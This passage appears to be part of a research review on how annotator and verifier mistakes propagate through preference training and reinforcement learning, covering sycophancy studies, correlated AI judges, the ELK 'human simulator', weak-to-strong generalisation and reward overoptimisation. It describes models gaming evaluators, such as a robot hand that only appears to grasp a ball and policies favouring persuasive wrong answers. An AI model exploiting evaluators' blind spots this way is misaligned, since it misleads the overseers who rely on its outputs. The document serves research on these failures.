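The reversed pair explains the same behaviour, takes hardly any more code to describe and gives the person the opposite values. Some explanations, such as that every choice was exactly what the person wanted, are simpler than the true one because they do not have to describe any biases. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument is only semi-formal and assumes a "reasonable" language.

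The standard loss for preference training comes close to that overly simple explanation. Its Bradley–Terry model allows for occasional lapses, but whatever annotators choose more often counts as what they value. To do better, a developer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, the developer might assume that an annotator's choice after running a full test suite reflects her values better than her choice after ten minutes of reading. The labels alone don't establish this, though few people would dispute it.

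The same ambiguity affects methods for estimating how reliable annotators are. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each annotator a competence β, from 1 for an ideal annotator through 0 for a random one to −1 for one who systematically picks the worse item. The probability of a label is then

σ(β × (r(winner) − r(loser)))

The label probabilities depend only on the product of annotator competence and score difference. Reversing the sign of every score and every competence therefore leaves them unchanged, even though the best output becomes the worst and the experts now tend to pick the worse output. Shejole and colleagues centre the scores and fix their scale, but neither step determines the sign. The sign has to come from elsewhere, such as an assumption that most annotators do better than chance, which fails on the hard tenth.

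Xu and colleagues face a similar difficulty with single comparisons. They correct the DPO loss for each pair's flip rate. When the policy is undecided about a pair, their formula gives a label with a 20% flip rate 60% of its usual weight in training. A label with a 50% flip rate gets no weight, and one with a 70% flip rate gets −40%, so training moves towards the output the annotator rejected. This would repair the hard tenth if the developer knew the flip rates. Xu and colleagues estimate them from the two outputs' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and the gap between the policy's scores for them. These features may show that a pair is hard to judge. But annotators who would prefer A and have a 70% flip rate produce the same labels as annotators who would prefer B and have a 30% flip rate. The method starts by relying on what the policy has learned early in training, which would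 not help on pairs where the policy has already learned the majority's mistake.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how closely each annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy. How well the adjustment works depends on how accurately the developer judges what annotators know.

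### How wrong the model of the annotator can be

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters how quickly small inaccuracies spoil the result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for systems that infer rewards from people's actions, not from comparisons. Their first theorem shows that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum possible. To prove this, they construct a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, and they consider such a person unlikely in practice.

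Their second theorem limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising the reward for one action has made a person less likely to choose another, raising it further must not make that other action more likely. Hong and colleagues checked the result in small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using simulated biases and data from real people. Where the assumption was likely to hold, small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the reward.

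The theorem is encouraging for mild biases on ordinary tasks, but less so for hard comparisons. Its bound is small only if the model of the annotators is nearly right, and a model that assumes they are correct 80% of the time is badly wrong where they are correct 30% of the time. The divergence is also an average over situations, so an error confined to a tenth of them adds only a tenth of its size to the average. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique true reward, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

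Larger errors in the model were damaging in the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), where an observer inferred rewards from people with various known irrationalities. Wrongly assuming that these people were rational apart from random noise did far more harm than the differences between irrationalities. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because she could not see a larger one further off, much as an annotator may be unable to see a bug. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that she valued the two rewards almost equally.

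### What people miss on hard questions

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts correctly answered only 34% of the questions in GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed.

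Non-experts could score 34% without agreeing on a wrong answer. If their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would attract 22% of answers, and the right answer would still be the most common. Much of the result may therefore be close to guessing. The GPQA Diamond subset consists of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, even with time and a search engine. Because the questions were selected for this pattern, the subset shows that such questions exist but not how common they are.

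Recruiting people who call themselves experts may not help. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not and 80.8% for a local group of students with expertise in English. The recruitment platform may not have made clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

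Stronger evidence of a shared shortcut comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or with no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who had been asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the outputs that contained factual errors. Hosking and colleagues then checked a subset carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, they report these shares of outputs with a factual error:

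| Tone | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors marked by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The order of the tones is reversed between the two columns. The assertive outputs had the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, they would have caught more than half of the errors in the cautious outputs but only about one in eleven in the assertive ones. Tone may not explain the whole difference, since the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

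Carelessness does not seem to be the cause. In an earlier experiment by the same team, crowdworkers recruited in a similar way passed more than 97% of the attention checks. Their agreement about factual errors, corrected for chance, was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues consider good. This agreement does not show that they were right, because people who overlook the same errors will agree that an output has none.

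Flattery has a smaller but measurable effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue dataset by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a statistical model to these features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. Its predictions were right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen, although truthfulness also helped. In a separate test, people usually preferred answers that corrected a user's mistake, but sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed it.

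A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, which is too little to turn an 80% majority into a minority. But it could decide the outcome when annotators cannot judge the facts and would otherwise split evenly, and it would favour the flattering answer every time.

Later work suggests that sycophancy has more than one source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every version tested after post-training would drop a stated answer when the user objected, a behavior that was largely absent before post-training. Post-training includes imitation of written demonstrations as well as preference training, so this pattern alone does not show that preference labels caused the behavior.

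Shared misjudgements can also arise in more subjective tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts never disagreed over whether a reply in the conversations at issue dismissed or validated someone's feelings, but crowd annotators did confuse the two. One crowd annotator justified a rating with the phrase "I reconnected with an old friend", which does not directly communicate feelings. The annotator may have taken the mention of a friend as a sign of warmth, though a single example cannot show that others did the same.

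### Nine AI judges, two effective votes

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, tested whether a panel of models from different companies offers independent opinions. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair.

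The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Adding more models with the same correlation would never give the panel more than 2.6 effective votes.

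Errors can correlate just because every judge struggles with the same items. In the example with 20% and 70% error, annotators decide independently on each pair, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.12 across the dataset. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. This correction would not cover items that are hard for models but easy for people. The judges also shared a bias. In about half of their unanimous mistakes, they saw a contradiction where there was none, though contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers.

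Changing the set-up did not make the judges independent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all between models from different companies. Better voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the answer key to weight the judges. The result also held for preference labels. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers, the panel had 1.99 effective votes and was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

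Kohli estimates that panels of ten people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This is probably too high, because the answer key for those items is the human majority. A mistake that most people share therefore counts as a correct answer, and the calculation leaves out the errors most relevant here.

AI judges may also share the limits of moderately expert people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), near-experts rated long research reports in fields close to their own, and specialists rated reports in their exact specialities. An AI judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the near-experts' ratings than with the specialists', although on one measure it agreed more with the specialists. If the specialists are right where the two groups differ, replacing the near-experts with the AI judge would preserve many of the near-experts' mistakes.

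### Judging a stronger model's answers

A judge that works well on today's answers may fail on answers from stronger models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models assess one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges had no answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

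The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model did not face a different set. This judge and the stronger model come from the same developer and may share some errors, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which produces a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. Newer judges would presumably catch more of these mistakes, but they will also have to assess answers from newer models.

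Gupta and Joshi also report that judges in the same study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong.

On problems that the models solved only 10–30% of the time, judges that were better at solving problems were hardly better at assessing solutions. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. In mathematics, it levelled off at around 65%. In verbal reasoning, it was below the 50% expected from coin tosses, so J was negative, meaning the judges accepted wrong solutions at a higher rate than correct ones.

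## Whether the trained model copies its annotators' mistakes

Suppose most annotators pick the program with tidier comments whenever they cannot find the bug. A reward model trained on their labels may learn to predict their choices by scoring programs on tidiness. It may instead learn to do the task they were attempting, which is to judge whether programs work, because many labels do favour working programs and the underlying language model has read a great deal of code. The difference matters most on comparisons that annotators get wrong.

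### Two ways to fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the choice with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates machinery too complicated for people to follow, and it predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Its developers also want it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, so they train a question-answering component, the reporter, on situations simple enough for people to judge. Training could produce a "direct translator", which puts what the AI has inferred about the room into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

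If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it, the direct translator reports a theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The simulator gives the same answers whether or not the diamond is there, because the camera shows the same thing in both cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a pair of worlds like this.

If people answered every training question correctly, both reporters fit the training data equally well, and Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear which one training would produce. If people made any mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces those mistakes while the direct translator contradicts them.

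For preference labels, the size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Take the earlier dataset, in which annotators mislabel 20% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 70% of the time on the rest. On the reward-model loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice, three kinds of model would do as follows:

| Model | Chance it gives the better output, easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average loss |
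|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the better output equally everywhere | 75% | 75% | 0.562 |
| Favours it on easy pairs, undecided on hard ones | 80% | 50% | 0.520 |
| Predicts the annotators | 80% | 30% | 0.511 |

With unlimited labels, training would favour the third model. But its lead over the undecided model is less than 0.01 per label, so with few labels, what the model learned in pretraining may matter more. If annotators had instead made errors at random, at the same 25% rate, a model that predicted their labels would also give the better output a 75% chance of being chosen on every pair. It would therefore rank every pair correctly and not copy the annotators' mistakes.

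In an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives another reason to expect a human simulator. A model that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability, but it may have to learn from scratch how to translate its own picture of the world into human language. He also says that many optimists in machine learning expect sufficiently capable models to learn to report what they believe instead, at least with the right training strategy.

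### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A direct test would need a model that outperforms people on some task, and a reliable answer key for that task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) avoided this requirement by using a weak AI model in place of the human annotator. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

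They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained the same larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. When a student outperforms its supervisor, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and they measure it by the share of the performance gap recovered:

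(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, including sentiment analysis and commonsense reasoning, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

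The reward-modelling data came from ChatGPT's training, so a "correct" label was whatever a human annotator had chosen. The experiment therefore tested whether a student would copy a small model's errors in predicting those choices. It could not test whether the student would avoid the annotators' own mistakes, because avoiding them would have lowered its score. Burns and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning step, so they trained no policy that could exploit the reward models' errors.

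The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if both made some of the same errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but a developer needs correct labels to find that moment. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited data would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

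On the language tasks, changing the loss reduced the copying. The new loss rewarded the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the label. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change made results slightly worse for smaller students.

The students' internal representations may also have been more accurate than their answers. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student's final layer. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student was fine-tuned on weak labels and 78% afterward, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model, although the model's own answers were less accurate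 than the classifier's.

### The same number of errors, arranged differently

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. They began with linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in that representation, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly. They compared three sets of labels:

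- The supervisor's own labels. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it copied the supervisor's errors.
- Correct labels with random flips, matched to the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- The labels of a supervisor with 300 features, with random flips added. The student came close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

The third result separates the two kinds of error within one dataset. Training averaged out the random flips but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

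They then fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a weak model. They flipped labels at random in one set, and in others they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions on which a strong model was most confidently right. The share of the gap recovered varied widely between these sets. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a weak model's errors often improved first and copied the errors later. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began copying them much sooner.

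The mistakes annotators make when they share a shortcut are probably more like the errors on the longest questions than like randomly flipped labels, because they also depend on something visible in the text.

Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak model's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence-rewarding loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed clear gains. Ordinary preference training does not put annotators' verdicts in the prompt, but a model that could predict those verdicts very accurately would be in a similar position.

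### Which errors a student inherits

Theorists have worked out simple cases in which a student must outgrow its supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, build on an earlier result by Charikar and colleagues, in which the student's gain depends on how badly it fits the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor's score for each item is the true score plus an error. The student can represent only certain functions, and training under squared loss finds the one closest to the supervisor's scores. The error then has two parts: an inherited part, which the student can represent, and a filtered part, which it cannot. The parts are at right angles, so their squares add:

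supervisor's squared error = inherited² + filtered²

student's squared error = A + inherited²

A is the squared error the student would have if it trained on correct scores. The student beats its supervisor when filtered² is greater than A.

A reward model can represent an annotator's bias toward long answers, since length is visible in the text. Her mood that day isn't visible there, so training filters out its effect. Two annotators with equally large errors can therefore affect the trained model very differently. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student model's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error.

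Unlabelled data is not always enough to tell whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors give the same scores and the students learn the same functions, but the true scores differ. In the first world, one supervisor has a squared error of 3.25 and its student has 4.25, so training made things worse. In the second, that supervisor has a squared error of 11.25 and its student has 8.25, so training helped. Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

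The proofs cover students that depend linearly on their labels, such as a new last layer on a frozen network, but not fine-tuning a whole language model. Read loosely, they suggest that larger students should copy more of their supervisor's mistakes, because they can represent more of them.

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and were trained to match every label. This is probably because training was short. A large pretrained model may already represent the task well and need only a few examples to pick it up, whereas the particular mistakes of a smaller supervisor take longer to learn. A student's capacity limits which errors it can copy, but in a short training run, what it learns also depends on how easy it is to learn.

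Burns and colleagues warn that this finding may not carry over to human annotators. Their student models had never been trained to imitate small models, but language models train on vast amounts of human writing. A superhuman model might therefore easily predict what people will say, including their mistakes. If so, larger models could copy human annotators' mistakes more, even though larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less in these experiments.

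They also point out that the students' pretraining text probably contained human discussions of similar tasks, which would have made the right answers easier to draw out. To check this, they used image models, with AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right on 56.6% of photographs, as the supervisor. The students were linear classifiers on top of DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore does not require the student to have seen labelled examples before, but the experiment does not show how easily a model can imitate people.

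### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

Two teams have tested whether models copy wrong labels during reinforcement learning, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that some models tolerate wrong reference answers on 70% of problems. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that wrong answers did damage at every noise level they tried. Both teams replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones the model had produced, so the model could be rewarded for repeating its own mistakes.

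| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Tasks | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles | Mathematics |
| False reference answer | The model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts | Wrong answers from the same model |
| Check that it was wrong | Automatic | Automatic, then GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and samples checked by hand |
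| Main result | Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science at up to 70% wrong; Llama in those subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, degraded from 50% | 1.5 points below clean training at 10% wrong, 9.8 points below at 100% |

How the labels were made helps explain how any model could tolerate 70% of them being false. When Lv and colleagues flipped a question's rewards, every wrong answer to it earned full reward. Here, a wrong answer is rewarded only if it matches the one false reference answer. Suppose a third of the model's wrong answers do. With 70% of reference answers false, correct answers are rewarded 30% of the time and wrong answers 70% × ⅓ ≈ 23% of the time. J, the difference between the two rates, is still positive, and it reaches zero only when 75% of reference answers are false. But the model may give the rewarded wrong answer more often as it trains, which would lower this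 threshold towards 50%.

Both teams used this construction, so it cannot explain why they disagree, but the extra checks may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and Kang started from a dataset that earlier researchers had described as entirely wrong. In a sample of 20 of its "incorrect" answers, 8 were correct, because a problem had several valid answers or the automatic checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the data. If the same share of Rahman and colleagues' false answers were correct, the share of wrong answers in their data would be about 59%, not 70%. That would make learning easier, but most of the reference answers would still be wrong.

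The choice of model and task explains even less of the disagreement. Zhu and Kang trained a Qwen model on mathematics, a combination that Rahman and colleagues found to tolerate bad labels. Zhu and Kang's training settings differed, with a learning rate five times as high, but neither team tested whether the difference affected the results.

The two teams' findings probably conflict mostly because they define tolerance differently. Rahman and colleagues checked whether a model still improved, and described results with up to 30% false answers as close to clean training in most settings. Zhu and Kang measured the distance from clean training and found losses at 10%. When Rahman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on just eight correctly labelled problems, it gained about 30 points on MATH-500, and a loss of a few points is easy to call robustness next to a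 gain that large.

In a control experiment, Zhu and Kang rewarded the same model for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right. Training on entirely wrong reference answers did no better than this and left the model 8.5 to 10 points below clean training. So the improvement that remains with bad labels need not come from any correct information in them. Lv and colleagues had similarly found that rewarding stock phrases produced most of the improvement in a Qwen model.

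Entirely wrong labels also did damage that did not show up with a single attempt per problem. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts, the model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training. It had earned rewards 149% higher on average from the false answers than from correct ones, and its outputs had become less varied. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

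Accuracy fell even further, to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's, when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the reference answers. This does not contradict the cancellation argument, which requires correct labels to outweigh random ones, because almost none of the labels here were correct. GRPO may also have amplified lucky guesses, because it divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. One lucky match among 16 answers therefore pushes the model almost four times as hard as a correct answer does in an evenly split group.

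### Why some models copy more than others

Rahman and colleagues built all their false answers in the same way, so model and task do explain the differences within their own results. In mathematics, Llama's average reward during training was nearly the same however many reference answers were wrong. It fitted false answers about as easily as true ones, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. When trained on only eight correctly labelled problems, Llama came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while the Qwen mathematics model took 302 steps and improved more on new problems.

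Rahman and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning, using OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether the steps in each response supported its final answer. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem.

They then prepared a small Llama base model differently for reinforcement learning, training it first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. When it was prepared with the written reasoning alone, it did not improve meaningfully at that error rate, and when it was prepared with the mathematical text followed by solutions without reasoning, it improved only modestly.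 Tolerance of wrong labels therefore depends heavily on what a model has already learned, which supports the view that labels mainly draw out existing ability. These results also suggest that tolerance will be weakest on tasks where the model has little relevant training, as with Qwen on graph puzzles.

Zhu and Kang also studied a dataset containing human mistakes, which neither team's mathematics experiments involved. In this dataset, BIRD, people had written database queries to answer questions asked in ordinary English. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples and found errors in 372 (62%). They corrected these, trained five large models on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

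These errors come from ambiguous questions and complicated databases, so some of them probably recur in similar examples. Zhu and Kang also tried a method that adjusts rewards for a known error rate and assumes errors are independent. It didn't consistently improve results, and the models stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data. But Zhu and Kang could find and correct these errors, so judging the examples was still within human competence.

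## How optimisation turns repeated mistakes into behaviour

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used preference training to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with a person choosing between pairs of short video clips in place of a programmed reward. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, so it only looked as if it was holding the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

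The same method had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, but a backflip is easy to judge from a video. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the failed grasp to the evaluators' single viewpoint. Anyone watching from that angle could have made the same mistake, so labels from more people would probably not have corrected it.

The mistake was probably rare at first, because the hand began with random movements and few of these would have put it exactly between the camera and the ball. A developer who tested the evaluators on early clips might well have found them reliable. The misleading position became common during training, though the evaluators' judgement did not get worse.

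### How a policy changes its own error rate

In the experiments with random flips, researchers set a fixed error rate. An annotator's overall error rate, by contrast, depends on how often she misjudges each style of answer and how often the policy produces that style. Training can therefore raise her overall error rate, even if she judges each style as accurately as before, by making the policy produce more of the answers she misjudges.

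Suppose annotators approve 90% of correct answers, and the policy can write in a plain or a persuasive style. It is right slightly less often in the persuasive style, but annotators approve many more of the wrong answers:

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 40% | 30% |
| Approval of correct answers | 90% | 90% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 20% | 70% |
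| Approval of all answers | 48% | 76% |
| Labels that are wrong | 16% | 52% |

The approval rates come from adding the two ways to win approval:

plain: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

persuasive: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76

Training rewards approval, so it selects the persuasive style. As the policy moves to that style, approval rises from 48% to 76%, accuracy falls from 40% to 30%, and labelling error rises from 16% to 52%. A developer who measured labelling error before training would have found 16%, a rate that did little damage in the flipping experiments.

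The persuasive style could earn more approval than the plain style even if it were much less persuasive. At 30% accuracy, it does so once annotators approve more than 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% of the plain style's wrong answers.

A KL penalty can limit the change. If the reward is the approval rate and the policy can change only its choice of style, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the persuasive style by exp(0.28/β), where 0.28 is that style's advantage in approval rate and β is the weight of the penalty. A policy that starts with 10% persuasive answers ends with 97% at β = 0.05, but with only 16% at β = 0.5. The stronger penalty would limit a change to a better style just as much.

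Rad and colleagues' rule also fails in this example. It says that J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, sets the speed and direction of learning. J is 0.7 for the plain style and 0.2 for the persuasive one, so it stays above zero throughout and accuracy should rise, but it falls. The rule assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of approval. If that were true here, approval would depend only on accuracy, and training would favour the plain style.

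### Earlier evidence of overoptimisation

Researchers first measured this kind of reversal with imperfect reward models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with different KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

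Human labels were too expensive for a detailed study, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Its score counted as the true quality of an answer. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, and they then optimised policies against the smaller models. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

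R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The true score rises to a peak and then falls, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores and less overoptimisation. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the true score reached at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

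Random noise in the scores does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of score brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gain can be small but never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length when it no longer helps.

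The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula fitted DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a formula for how it changes the curve.

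None of the labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment were wrong, because the large reward model always chose the answer it scored higher. The overoptimisation came entirely from what the smaller reward models had failed to learn. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out mistakes in the labels, and give the robot hand as an example. More labels would not fix such mistakes. In the two-style example, extra labels would only make the reward model favour the persuasive style more reliably.

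### Injected errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the reward itself using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because every sum has a known answer, they could add a chosen error to a perfect verifier and track true accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new problems.

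Some of the errors were random. Others were systematic false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, or systematic false positives, such as approving any answer that contained a particular word. After training, the models solved these shares of 500 new problems at the first attempt:

| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
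| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approved half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approved wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approved any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approved any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
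| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the effect of random errors and systematic false negatives as delay, meaning that accuracy lags behind clean training but ends close to it. The OLMo model with half of its correct answers rejected fits this description poorly, because it was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. Systematic false positives led either to a plateau, where accuracy stops rising too early, or to collapse, where it falls.

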